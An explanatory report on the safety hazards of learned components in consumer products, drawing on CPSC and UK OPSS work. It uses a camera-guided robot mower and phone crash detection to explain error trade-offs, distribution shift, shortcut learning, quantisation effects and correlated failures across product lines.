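# Safety hazards of machine learning in consumer products: failures, unsafe interactions and changes after sale

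## Learned components and product safety: the background

A learned component is a part of a product whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Phones use learned components to recognise faces, smart speakers to turn speech into commands, some thermostats to set heating schedules, and cars to detect pedestrians. When a learned component goes wrong in a product that moves, heats, cuts or raises an alarm, someone may get hurt.

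In May 2021, staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that oversees most household goods, set out three concerns in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products*. These were system failures; dangerous interactions among the system, its user and the environment; and changes in the system as it adapts to data and to over-the-air updates (new software or a new model that the maker sends over a network). The staff worried most about products in which the technology performs a safety function, though they also expected it to help people detect and avoid hazards.

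Each page of the document carries a notice that the Commission had neither reviewed nor accepted it. The staff proposed a programme of work and made no finding against any product. No statute required the agency to regulate AI specifically, but its authority over consumer products covers whatever a maker builds into them. A different agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates car safety.

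### How a learned component works

Older robotic lawnmowers stay inside a boundary their owner has marked and turn when they bump into something. A programmer wrote those rules, and another programmer can read them. A mower that steers by camera has to tell from the pixels in an image whether a child is in its path. Nobody can write adequate rules for this, because children crawl, sit still, wear green and are sometimes half hidden behind shrubs.

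The maker therefore uses a model, a mathematical function that turns an image into a number:

s = f(x; w)

Here x stands for the colour and brightness values in the image, and w for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function, of which there may be millions. The output s is the score, say between 0 and 1. A high score means that the image resembles the pictures of people in the maker's data. An engineer then adds an ordinary rule that stops the blade whenever s reaches a threshold t. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 per cent chance that someone is there only after the maker has checked the scores against known cases and corrected them.

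Training sets the parameters. People collect images and label each one "person" or "no person". A program starts with arbitrary parameters, computes scores for a batch of images, measures how far the scores are from the labels, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody writes a rule for what a child looks like, so if the system fails to recognise one, there is no written rule to check for the fault.

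A model can fit its training images so closely that it does badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Developers guard against this by dividing their data, and the UK Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Study on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Product Safety* (2021) describes the usual division into three sets. Developers use the training set to fit the model's parameters, the validation set to tune its settings, and the test set, which they hold back until the end, for an unbiased check of the finished model. The study gives the views of consultants at the Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services, not those of the office.

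Suppose the mower's test set holds 1,000 images with a person and 9,000 without. At a threshold of 0.5, the model scores 980 of the images with a person high enough to stop the blade. The other 20 are missed detections, a rate of 2 per cent. The model also scores 90 of the images without a person high enough to stop the blade, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If the engineer lowers the threshold to 0.3, missed detections might fall to 8 while false alarms rise to 450. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, so the maker needs a better model or better sensors to reduce both.

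The 2 per cent figure applies to images like those in the test set. If the maker photographed sunny lawns, the figure is poor evidence of performance at dusk. The consultants give a similar example of a security camera that may fail to identify objects in fading light because its data contain too few badly lit scenes.

### Hazard, harm and risk

In product safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm. A mower's blade is a hazard even while the mower sits in the shed. Harm is the injury or damage itself. The Office for Product Safety and Standards study divides it into material harm, to bodies and property, and immaterial harm, such as damage to mental health. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be.

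A model's error rate is therefore only one ingredient of risk. For the mower, a rough sum looks like this:

injuries = encounters × chance of a missed detection × chance that nothing else prevents contact

If 10,000 mowers each encounter a child twice a year, a model with a miss rate of 2 per cent will fail in 400 of the 20,000 encounters. If a guard or a bump sensor prevents contact in 99 cases out of 100, four injuries remain, compared with up to 400 without it. This calculation assumes that the miss rate per image is the same as the miss rate per encounter. A camera takes many images as the mower approaches, which gives the model several chances to detect the child, but successive images look alike, so a model that misses the child in the first may well miss the child in the rest.

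Robot mower blades were a hazard before manufacturers added cameras. In a test the consultants recount, the German consumer group Stiftung Warentest ran robot mowers at dummies of crawling children. Some mowers failed to stop in time and left serious cuts, and none stopped for a model of a child's hand. Some relied on shock sensors alone, which respond only on impact and sit some way above the ground. A good person-detector would lower that risk, but it would also add a new way for the mower to fail, and owners might watch the lawn less closely.

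The word "hazard" has a second use in this field. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Update on OPSS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research* (2024), by the same consultancy, uses the terms of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The OECD defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss on the lawn is therefore a hazard under the OECD definition, although the blade in the shed is not. The product-safety sense is the one that matters for design, because a maker can look for sources of harm before anything has happened.

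British and European liability law defines a defect as a lack of the safety that people are generally entitled to expect, whether because of the design, the manufacture or the instructions. This definition is hard to apply to learned components. In the 20 missed images above, no part broke and no line of code was wrong, and some rate of error is normal for any model of this kind.

Foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but could have expected from ordinary people, such as lifting the running mower to clear a clump of grass or letting it work while toddlers play nearby. A recall is the remedy for a dangerous product that people already own. CPSC staff say recalls apply to products that pose a "substantial product hazard" and give owners a repair, replacement or refund.

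### The CPSC staff's four questions

The staff proposed a framework of four questions so that investigators could use the three concerns in practice. Applied to the mower, the questions are as follows.

- **Do products have AI or machine-learning components?** An investigator screens for them. A camera is a hint, but it may only stream video to the owner's phone.
- **What are their functional features?** The model may merely find the edge of the lawn, or it may decide when the blade stops. The second job matters far more for safety.
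- **How do they affect consumers?** Here the staff wanted an analysis of foreseeable interactions and their consequences, such as a child running towards the machine.
- **"When AI/ML learns is the next iteration still safe and reliable?"** The staff wanted to establish whether, and how far, the technology changes the product or its use over time.

Students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute developed a method for the CPSC to screen products for AI and machine learning, which the CPSC report summarises. They counted a product as AI-capable if it had all four of data sources, algorithms, computation and connections. For machine learning, they looked for the ability to assess outputs, model changes and adapt behaviour over time. On a strict reading, the machine learning test would exclude a mower whose maker trained the model in a laboratory and never changed it again. Such a mower can still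 fail to detect a child because of gaps in its training data. The staff's definition of machine learning, taken from a 2021 defence act, could wrongly exclude the same kind of product because it describes systems that "automatically learn and improve".

Work on the framework continued for another year. In its announcement of a forum on testing, CPSC (2022) said more narrowly that products learn and evolve "in some cases", and asked how laboratories test components in isolation, whole products, and changes after purchase. Staff published a follow-up report, *Applied Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Test and Evaluation Program for Consumer Products*, on 24 August 2022, according to CPSC's *Other Technical Reports*. *CPSC Report Outlines Steps for AI/ML Safety Reviews* (2022), in the trade newsletter Product Safety Letter, summarised the report's four steps: screen products for the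 technology, assess what it can do, analyse whether it contributes to a hazard, and monitor whether it "evolves beyond safe parameters".

That last step requires someone to have defined the safe parameters, such as a maximum rate of missed detections in stated light conditions. The follow-up also covered the system around the model, the input data, how people interpret the outputs, and the surroundings. More recently, in August 2026, CPSC staff issued an AI strategy that covers the agency's own use of AI for tasks such as import screening and injury data analysis, but not AI inside products.

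### Four characteristics

The British consultants' 2021 study for the Office for Product Safety and Standards drew on interviews with 48 stakeholders and left out vehicles. The consultants identified four characteristics that set these products apart from ordinary ones.

Mutability is a product's capacity to change its behaviour over time. Opacity means that buyers often do not know a product contains a learned component, and that specialists may be unable to explain why a complex model gave a particular output. Data needs are the large quantities of good, representative data that the model's accuracy depends on. Autonomy is the capacity to act without a person approving each step. The mower is highly autonomous because it keeps cutting without anyone confirming that it should. A thermostat is also autonomous, but less is at stake from minute to minute.

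A model can be opaque to the manufacturer too. One industry interviewee told the consultants that some manufacturers use pre-trained models without seeing the training data or the details of the model. A mower company in that position could measure how often the detector misses a child on its own test lawn, but would have trouble predicting where else the detector will fail.

In 2024 the consultants kept the list but demoted opacity to a consequence of "adaptivity", a term from UK government policy that they called analogous to mutability. But as the government uses the term, adaptivity includes the fact that developers trained the system, while mutability concerns change over time. A model can be opaque without changing after it leaves the factory. There was also little evidence that these characteristics hurt people in practice. In both studies the consultants judged most of the harms theoretical,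 and the Office for Product Safety and Standards update found only 167 consumer-product entries among 11,536 in an OECD database of news reports.

### Fixed, updated and learning products

The label "smart" is a poor guide to whether a product contains a learned component. It usually means that the product has a network connection or an app. A kettle that its owner can switch on from a phone may contain no learned component, and a robot vacuum cleaner may navigate by hard-coded rules. A product with no internet connection can also contain a trained model. Interviewees told the consultants in 2021 that some products advertised as AI contain none, and the market figures do not separate products that use a model from those that don't. In 2023, for example, 8 per cent of British consumers said they owned a smart washing machine, but this figure does not show how many of the machines used a model.

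Standards writers have reason to distinguish the categories. In slides from a March 2021 forum, published by CPSC (2021), Deborah Prince of the safety-standards organisation UL began with traditional products, which have requirements for construction, marking and instructions. Adding software raises concerns about communication signals, security and the safety of updates. Adding AI also requires defining the conditions in which the product can operate safely and deciding what happens when it leaves them.

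Among products that do have a learned component, three cases call for different treatment.

**The model is fixed at sale.** Its parameters do not change after the product leaves the factory. The European Commission, quoted in the Office for Product Safety and Standards study, said a product's AI would usually be "frozen" and would not learn in operation. Examples include an offline mower with a trained person-detector, and a washing machine that chooses its cycle from the weight and fabric of the load, as long as its maker sends it no new model. A test before sale therefore covers the same model that the customer uses, although the surroundings may change, for example if the family has a baby or the lens gets dirty.

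**The maker replaces the model through updates.** The model's parameters stay fixed between updates, and each update usually changes them for every owner at once. Manufacturers told the consultants that they often correct or improve models this way. Smart speakers are the clearest household example, because much of their speech recognition runs on the company's servers. The Office for Product Safety and Standards update describes Amazon's plan to move its Alexa assistant to a large language model (a model trained on vast amounts of text), which would change what the speaker could do without changing its hardware. Many connected cars are also updated this way. A test result applies only to the version tested, so somebody has to decide how much of the testing to repeat for the next one.

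**The product learns in use.** Data from an owner change how that owner's product behaves. The Nest Learning Thermostat learns a household's preferred temperatures and programs itself in about a week. Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner's face, adapts to small changes in the face. After a large change, such as the loss of a full beard, it requires the passcode before it updates the stored face data. Robot vacuum cleaners that map a home and store their routes also adapt, but the model that recognises obstacles may stay the same when the map changes. A phone with Face ID also receives updates from Apple, so one product can fall under two of these headings.

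The consultants could not establish how common the third case is. Several manufacturers told them that their products had not changed extensively after sale, but these companies have the most reason to say so. Such changes could still create a hazard. For example, a mower might raise its stopping threshold a little each time its owner overrides a false alarm. The owner would get fewer interruptions, but the rate of missed detections would gradually rise, and no engineer would have approved the new setting. Two mowers from the same production line would then behave differently. According to CPSC staff, speakers on the consumer-safety panel at the 2021 forum warned that such changes make a product hard to evaluate after an incident. A laboratory that buys a new mower to investigate an injury would be testing one with the original threshold.

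## Why a learned component can fail without a coding error

Tesla recalled some Cybertruck pickups with software older than release 2025.38.3. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Front Parking Lamp Intensity*, the vehicle's controller software could make the front parking lamps brighter than a federal standard permits. This is an ordinary software defect because the standard sets a maximum, a light meter shows that the lamp exceeds it, and an engineer can look for the instruction that set the brightness.

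The robot mower's person-detector missed 20 of the 1,000 people in its test images, even though its code had no errors.

| Question | Conventional defect | Learned failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specification to violate? | Usually. The lamp had a legal maximum. | In part. The maker can set a target miss rate but cannot write down the right output for every image. |
| Can an engineer locate the fault? | Often, in a few lines of code or a setting. | Sometimes, in the code or the data. Parameters are much harder to read. |
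| Can an engineer reproduce it? | Usually, with the same inputs and settings. Timing faults are harder. | Usually, with the same model and the exact sensor data. A restaged scene may give a different result. |
| Does the repair stay local? | Often, and the code shows what depends on the changed part. | Often not. Retraining shifts many parameters at once. |

Developers of traditional software normally define the expected behaviour in advance, so any mismatch counts as a bug. When a trained network fails, the cause may lie in the program, the data or the framework (the library of ready-made code that runs the training), according to *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024). *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) adds the trained model and the scripts that install it. If the cause lies in the model, an engineer has little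 to read because the parameters encode the behaviour. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (2022) calls it "hardly possible" for people to debug such behaviour.

A failure is fairly easy to reproduce if the investigator has the original input. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, ran five models twice on the same data and got identical outputs. Recreating the input is harder. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, ran one model on several kinds of phone and found that 14 to 17 per cent of nearly identical images got a different classification on at least one of them. Much of the difference came from how each phone processed and compressed the picture. So if a mower doesn't save its camera images, an investigator who puts a doll in the same spot a week later may see the mower stop as it should.

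Retraining a model to fix one fault can change how it handles other cases, because training may adjust every parameter. If the maker adds 500 pictures of crawling children and trains the model again, the changes may affect parameters that helped it recognise adults. The new version can then fail in some cases that the old one handled correctly. Developers call these failures regressions.

### Average error depends on the conditions

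A model's overall error rate is an average over the conditions in which people use it:

overall error = share₁ × error₁ + share₂ × error₂ + …

Each share is the fraction of cases that fall under one condition, and the shares add up to 1. Suppose a recogniser is right 99.8 per cent of the time in clear air and 60 per cent in fog. If fog makes up 2 per cent of cases, the overall error is 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 40, or about 1 per cent, and the maker can advertise 99 per cent accuracy. If the same recogniser is used where fog makes up 30 per cent of cases, the error is 0.70 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 40, or about 12 per cent, and accuracy drops to about 88 per cent.

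Fog accounts for four fifths of the errors even in the place with little fog. An owner who goes out on a foggy evening gets 60 per cent accuracy, whatever the yearly average is.

The average is even more misleading when the backup gets worse in the same conditions. Suppose the recogniser is in a car, and the driver fails to correct its errors 1 per cent of the time in clear air but 20 per cent of the time in fog, because the driver can't see well either. If 2 per cent of cases occur in fog, an error gets past both in about 16 cases per 10,000. Multiplying the recogniser's average error rate by the driver's average failure rate would give only 1.4, because that calculation ignores the fact that both fail more often in fog.

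In tests on real images, the size of the effect varied with the condition. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They measured average precision, which rises when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. Compared with clear weather, the score fell by 0 to 3 per cent in fog, 16 to 24 per cent in snow, 19 to 35 per cent in rain and 50 to 63 per cent at night. Fog affected these detectors much less than it affected the invented recogniser. One of the better detectors found 55 per cent of the people in clear daytime scenes and 36 per cent at night.

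That detector's overall score rose slightly in fog, but its score for people fell by 10 per cent. Better scores for buses and trucks raised the average, though the fog images contained only 23 buses. The bad-weather images came from a different collection from the clear ones, so some of the losses may reflect different cameras and streets.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter about Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system Full Self-Driving, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for separate maximum detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

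### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in which the product is used. In the fog example, only the mix of conditions changes. The shift was harder for the detectors in the weather tests because their training data contained no night scenes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) classifies such changes by what differs. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not, as when a developer trains a vision model on daytime images and a customer uses it at night. In a label shift, some answers become more common, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same. In a concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes.

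A label shift can be dangerous without making the model worse. The mower's test set had people in 10 per cent of its images. Suppose a family has a baby and people now appear in 40 per cent of the images from its lawn. With the same miss rate of 2 per cent, missed detections rise from 20 to 80 per 10,000 images. A concept shift might affect a washing machine that chooses its cycle from the weight of the load and the amount of water it absorbs. If a new fabric gave the same readings as cotton but shrank in hot water, the machine would still choose the cotton cycle, which would now be wrong.

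These cases need different repairs. More night images may fix a weakness at night, while the washing machine needs new labels or a sensor that can tell the fabrics apart. More data won't help if the low sun whites out the camera picture, because the image then contains no information about the child for any model to recover. The maker then needs a different camera or a second kind of sensor.

### Accidental cues

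A model may get the right answers in training for the wrong reason. If the mower company took its photos of children on sunny afternoons and its photos of empty lawns in the morning, long shadows might distinguish the two sets as well as the children do. Training can use any feature that reduces error, so the model may learn to detect shadows instead of children. Researchers call this shortcut learning, the subject of *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Testing will not reveal the problem if the test images come from the same photo sessions.

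There are many real examples. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes medical models that relied on markings identifying the hospital and image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags. A model for sheet-metal work predicted product quality from the production speed when it should have used the forces applied to the metal.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports that networks trained on data in which several cues predicted the answer equally well tended to rely on simple ones, such as colour. The proposed explanation is that far more parameter settings produce a solution based on a simple cue, so training is more likely to reach one. This is a problem for manufacturers because associating a green background with the absence of people is simpler than recognising the shape of a crawling child.

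An accidental cue can sometimes improve a model's test score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) discuss a model for skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous, perhaps using information that was not in the photograph. The highest-scoring model on that data has to use the ink, but a model meant to help with the diagnosis would be given images taken before any doctor had marked the skin.

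### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues focused more on cases where the data neither favours the wrong cue nor rules it out. A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere.

A toy version of the mower's detector shows how. Let it use two features, each either 0 or 1:

s = a × shape + b × movement

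Suppose every child in the training data was moving and nothing else was. Both features are then 1 whenever a child is present and 0 otherwise, so any a and b that add up to 1 give perfect scores. If a child later sits still on the lawn, shape is 1, movement is 0, and the score is a. With a threshold of 0.5, the blade stops if training happened to end with a = 0.8, but keeps turning if it ended with a = 0.3. The maker's test could not distinguish the two models because it contained no child sitting still.

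D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier with the same data and code. They changed only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting parameters. The copies performed almost identically on the normal test, with an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the normal test was a poor predictor of its score on the distorted images.

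Pairs of copies also disagreed more often on pictures of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions. They gave different answers for 51 per cent of these pictures, compared with 25 per cent for the same kinds of object in the normal test.

The team also made ten versions of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease, again differing only in random choices, and tested them on images from a type of camera not used for the training images. Accuracy varied more between versions on these images than on the standard test. Across ten versions of a skin-condition model, accuracy varied more for some skin types than overall, but the researchers called this result exploratory, and chance could explain most of it.

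Pixelation lowered the 50 copies' accuracy by about 56 points on average, and choosing the seed that handled it best would have recovered only a few of those points. Most of the loss came from distribution shift. The differences between seeds matter more when interpreting test scores, because a maker that retrains its model with the same recipe and gets the same score may have a product that behaves differently on the lawns it didn't test.

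Later work has found the same thing in other fields. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) examines models of financial data that have equal error but have learned different functions. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that equally accurate models could give conflicting predictions for the same patient. Larger, more accurate models conflicted less, as did groups of models that could decline to answer when their members disagreed. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues also found that copies of a bigger classifier trained on far more data disagreed less, though they still disagreed on a quarter of the unusual pictures. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) looks for the smallest extra test that can distinguish two models with equal scores, which for the toy mower would be one picture of a child sitting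 still.

### Confident wrong answers

A model returns a score for any image, even if the lawn is covered in snow or a leaf is stuck to the lens. Training pushes the scores of the labelled images towards 0 or 1, but it does not directly limit the scores of images unlike them. The mower may therefore give an image of a child in the snow a score of 0.02, as it would for an empty lawn.

Calibration is the match between scores and results. If only 60 of 100 detections with scores near 0.9 are right, the gap is 0.3. Expected calibration error sorts the detections into bands by score and averages the gaps:

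calibration error = sum over bands of (share of detections in the band × gap in the band)

Mahin and colleagues calculated this error for their five detectors. It stayed below 0.03 in all weathers for the three detectors from the YOLO family, which are fast and widely used. For a detector of a different design, called DETR, it was 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night. Overconfidence in bad conditions is therefore not inevitable, and it depends a good deal on the design. (The measure ignores direction, so a large value can also mean that a detector is too cautious.)

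YOLO's low calibration errors are only partly reassuring, because calibration error excludes the objects a model fails to detect. At night, one of the YOLO detectors became slightly better calibrated and its detections of people stayed about as reliable, but the share of people it missed rose from 45 to 64 per cent.

A separate monitor that checks whether the camera has a clear view would help, if it works. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's system encountered glare, dust or similar conditions. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system gave no alert about poor camera performance until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA has upgraded the investigation but has not concluded that there is a defect.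 It is unclear from the agency's summary whether the monitor was itself a learned component.

### Why a language model's answers vary

A language model generates its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one. In many assistants, the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.55 and "no" has 0.45, someone who asks the same question twice will get two different answers about half the time.

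The software can always take the most likely token instead. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, did this with small chat models of the kind that run on phones and laptops, and repeated runs of the same model gave identical text. But a tiny change to the model altered most replies, because one different token near the start leads to a different continuation. Small changes to the question can have a similar effect. D'Amour and colleagues cite work in which typing errors and unimportant changes of wording altered the output of language systems.

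A single answer, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant will behave in someone's kitchen. Kaya found that after very slight compression of the models, a few per cent of replies or more switched from compliance to refusal or the reverse, but the overall refusal rate hardly changed. A tester has to ask many questions, in many wordings, and compare rates.

### Compression to fit a device

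Phones and household products have limited memory and power, so developers often compress a model before installing it. They usually do this by quantisation, which rounds each parameter to one of a small set of values (256 values with 8 bits, 16 with 4 bits). The rounding changes every score slightly. Most decisions stay the same because most scores are far from the decision threshold. But if a mower stops only for detection scores of at least 0.5, a half-hidden child whose score was 0.51 before compression may get 0.49 afterwards, and the mower will no longer stop.

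Almost none of this has to show up in the accuracy figure. Rane converted the same standard image classifier to 8 bits with a common tool and tested it on 7,854 images. Accuracy fell by 0.15 percentage points, which most teams would accept, but about 4 per cent of the decisions changed. The compressed model corrected 102 of the original's errors, made 114 new ones, and replaced one wrong answer with another in roughly a hundred more cases. Most of the changes were on images where the original model's top answer had only a narrow lead. Conversions that kept full precision changed no decisions.

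Locating the cause was difficult even in this controlled setting. When Rane restored one type of calculation at a time to full precision, no single type corrected more than 61 per cent of the changed decisions in any model. Two 8-bit copies that Rane made with the same tool disagreed on 3.4 per cent of images, only because the tool used different sample pictures to set its rounding. Two other networks, both designed for phones, lost between 2.6 and 84 points of accuracy at 8 bits, although an ordinary accuracy check would catch these losses. Rane ran the tests on computer processors, not phones, which may round differently.

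Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that compressed image models with similar overall scores differed sharply on a narrow set of images. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, saw the same in language models and called the changed answers "flips". Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found a simple way to estimate them. The method adds up the differences between the original's and the compressed copy's probabilities at each token, ignoring their signs, and halves the total. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the average of this figure came close to the share of token choices that changed, so an average of 0.04 means that roughly 4 per cent of the choices will differ.

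Compression can also affect safety behaviour that developers trained into a model. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), models compressed to 3 bits gave biased answers to 6 to 21 per cent of the test items they had previously answered without bias, while the standard measure of text quality worsened by less than 11 per cent in the most resilient model. Kaya found that compression to 4 bits had no consistent effect on refusals. One model refused harmful requests less often in one test, another refused more often in a different test, and a third showed no significant change. A different 4-bit format changed the first two models' refusals little. A laboratory that has tested the full-size model therefore still has to test the compressed copy that goes into the product.

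### Failures across a whole product line

Unlike bearings, which wear out one at a time, identical copies of a learned model don't wear and share every weakness from the first day. If a certain pattern of frost keeps one mower from detecting a child, it will probably do the same to every mower with the same learned model and camera.

The average number of failures need not be any higher, but the failures bunch together. Suppose 10,000 mowers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, so that 10 fail on an average day. For N products with a failure chance of p and a correlation of ρ between any two of them,

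variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

If the mowers' failures are uncorrelated, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the daily number of failures is about 3, and a day with 30 failures is extremely rare. A correlation of just 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 32. With perfect correlation, no mowers fail on an average of 999 days in 1,000, and all 10,000 fail on the remaining day. A repair service or hospital that planned for 10 cases a day would be badly unprepared for that day.

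Real product lines fall somewhere in between, because the mowers work on different lawns and their cameras capture different scenes. Shared conditions, such as the first frost, a heatwave or a fashion in garden furniture, make many mowers fail at around the same time. Small differences in lenses and image processing can make one mower fail where another does not, as the phone experiments by Cidon and colleagues suggest.

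Some recalls already cover vehicles according to the software they run. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis but does not sell them to the public, recalled its fleet in May 2026 because a vehicle might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, the recall followed an incident with one vehicle, and NHTSA (2026) put the number affected at 3,791. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo identified the affected vehicles by their software and driverless capability. Shared software also makes the remedy faster. By 20 April, before the formal recall, every affected vehicle had received new weather limits and maps.

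Backups also help less when their failures are correlated. Two independent detectors that each miss 2 per cent of children would both miss the same child once in 2,500 encounters. Two copies of one model given the same image would both miss the child once in 50, so the second copy would add nothing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that, in pairs of AI agents, a second instance of the same model gave "almost no independent evidence". Using models from different vendors reduced shared failures, but the models' failures were still strongly associated.

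Buying a second model from another company may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are large or come from the same company. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Sarna and Lin, two of whom work for the reinsurer Munich Re, found substantial correlations between models that shared algorithms, training data or a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt for many uses). Two rival brands of mower could have the same blind spot without either company knowing, if neither had seen the training data.

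### Are these hazards unique to machine learning?

Many of these problems also occur in conventional software. The Cybertruck lamps failed across a product line because the vehicles had the same code. A thermostat program that mishandles 29 February will pass every test its maker runs in March, which is in effect distribution shift. Large conventional programs can be very hard to read, and repairs to them also cause regressions.

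A program may also follow a bad specification perfectly. The robot mowers that relied on shock sensors did what their designers intended when they ran into child dummies. It is often hard to tell from the public record which kind of failure occurred in an automated vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that Waymo vehicles might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise the zone, because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Failure to recognise a zone sounds like a failure of a learned component, but an engineer could have written the priorities. In an earlier recall, Waymo vehicles moved off while a school bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions features designed to keep Waymo vehicles out of the way of priority vehicles, so a design decision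 may have played a part.

Shared blind spots existed in software before machine learning. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately from one specification would fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. A recent replication used 48 programs written by AI coding agents, which were also ordinary code, and it too found substantial common failures.

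The remaining difference is what people can do after they discover a failure. Once an engineer finds the fault with 29 February, anyone can state the correct behaviour for every leap year, read the corrected code and check each date. Nobody can do this for "stop if there is a child", because no written rule covers every child in every image, so the maker has to decide how many errors to accept and in which conditions. If the mower company retrains its model and the new version detects all 20 people the old one missed, that result covers only those 20 images. To find out whether the mower is safer, the company has to measure the miss rate again on new images.

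## Missed detections and false alarms in alarms, vehicles and home robots

The number of errors a maker should accept depends on what the product does with the model's score. A phone that wrongly reports a car crash wastes a dispatcher's time, and a car that wrongly detects an obstacle brakes when the road is clear. Missed detections can leave an injured driver without an ambulance or a pedestrian in the path of a moving car.

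### From a score to an action

In many products, the last step is to compare a score with a threshold, like the one that stops the mower's blade. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real events, because the scores of real and harmless events overlap. For example, some severe car crashes produce sensor readings much like those of a dropped phone, so any threshold within the overlap will miss some crashes and mistake some dropped phones for crashes.

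A maker can choose the threshold by weighing the two errors. Let p be the chance that an event is real, given what the sensors recorded. Let M be the harm from failing to act on a real event, and F the harm from acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If missing a crash is 100 times as bad as making a needless emergency call, a phone with crash detection should call whenever the chance of a crash is above 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. Many of its calls will then be false, though the design may still be sound. The emergency service has to deal with the false calls, but the maker chooses the threshold and the phone's owner benefits from the detection.

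### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Suppose 10 million people carry phones with a crash detector, and 10 of them have a severe crash each day. The detector recognises 95 per cent of severe crashes and raises one false alarm a day for every 100,000 phones.

true calls per day = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false calls per day = 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100

share of calls that are genuine = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 100) ≈ 9 per cent

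A phone's crash detector would give its owner a false alarm once every 100,000 days on average, or about 270 years, yet 91 per cent of the calls that reach dispatchers are false. This is because severe crashes have a low base rate, meaning they are rare. For every phone in a severe crash on a given day, about a million are not in one, and those million phones produce about ten false alarms.

Moving the threshold changes the mixture. The middle row below is the example just given, and the other two are equally invented.

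| Threshold | Crashes detected | False alarms per 100,000 phone-days | True calls per day | False calls per day | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 3 | 9.8 | 300 | 3% |
| Middle | 95% | 1 | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1 | 8.0 | 10 | 44% |

Raising the threshold from middle to high spares dispatchers 90 false calls a day, but the phones miss 1.5 more crashes a day. This is worthwhile only if missing a crash is less than 60 times as bad as a needless call. Catching more crashes would hardly help the dispatchers, because even if the phones caught every crash at the middle threshold, the share of calls that are genuine would rise only from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent.

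A trial of a learned fall detector produced the same pattern with real people. In *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications*, 23 people at high risk of falling carried phones for a total of 2,070 days. The model, a regularised logistic regression (a weighted sum of motion features converted into a probability), classified 14.9 million events. It detected 27 of the 37 falls and raised 45 false alarms, about one every 46 days. It correctly classified more than 99.9 per cent of the events that were not falls, but only 37.5 per cent of its 72 alarms were genuine. About 42 per cent of the false alarms were stumbles, which a carer might still want to know about.

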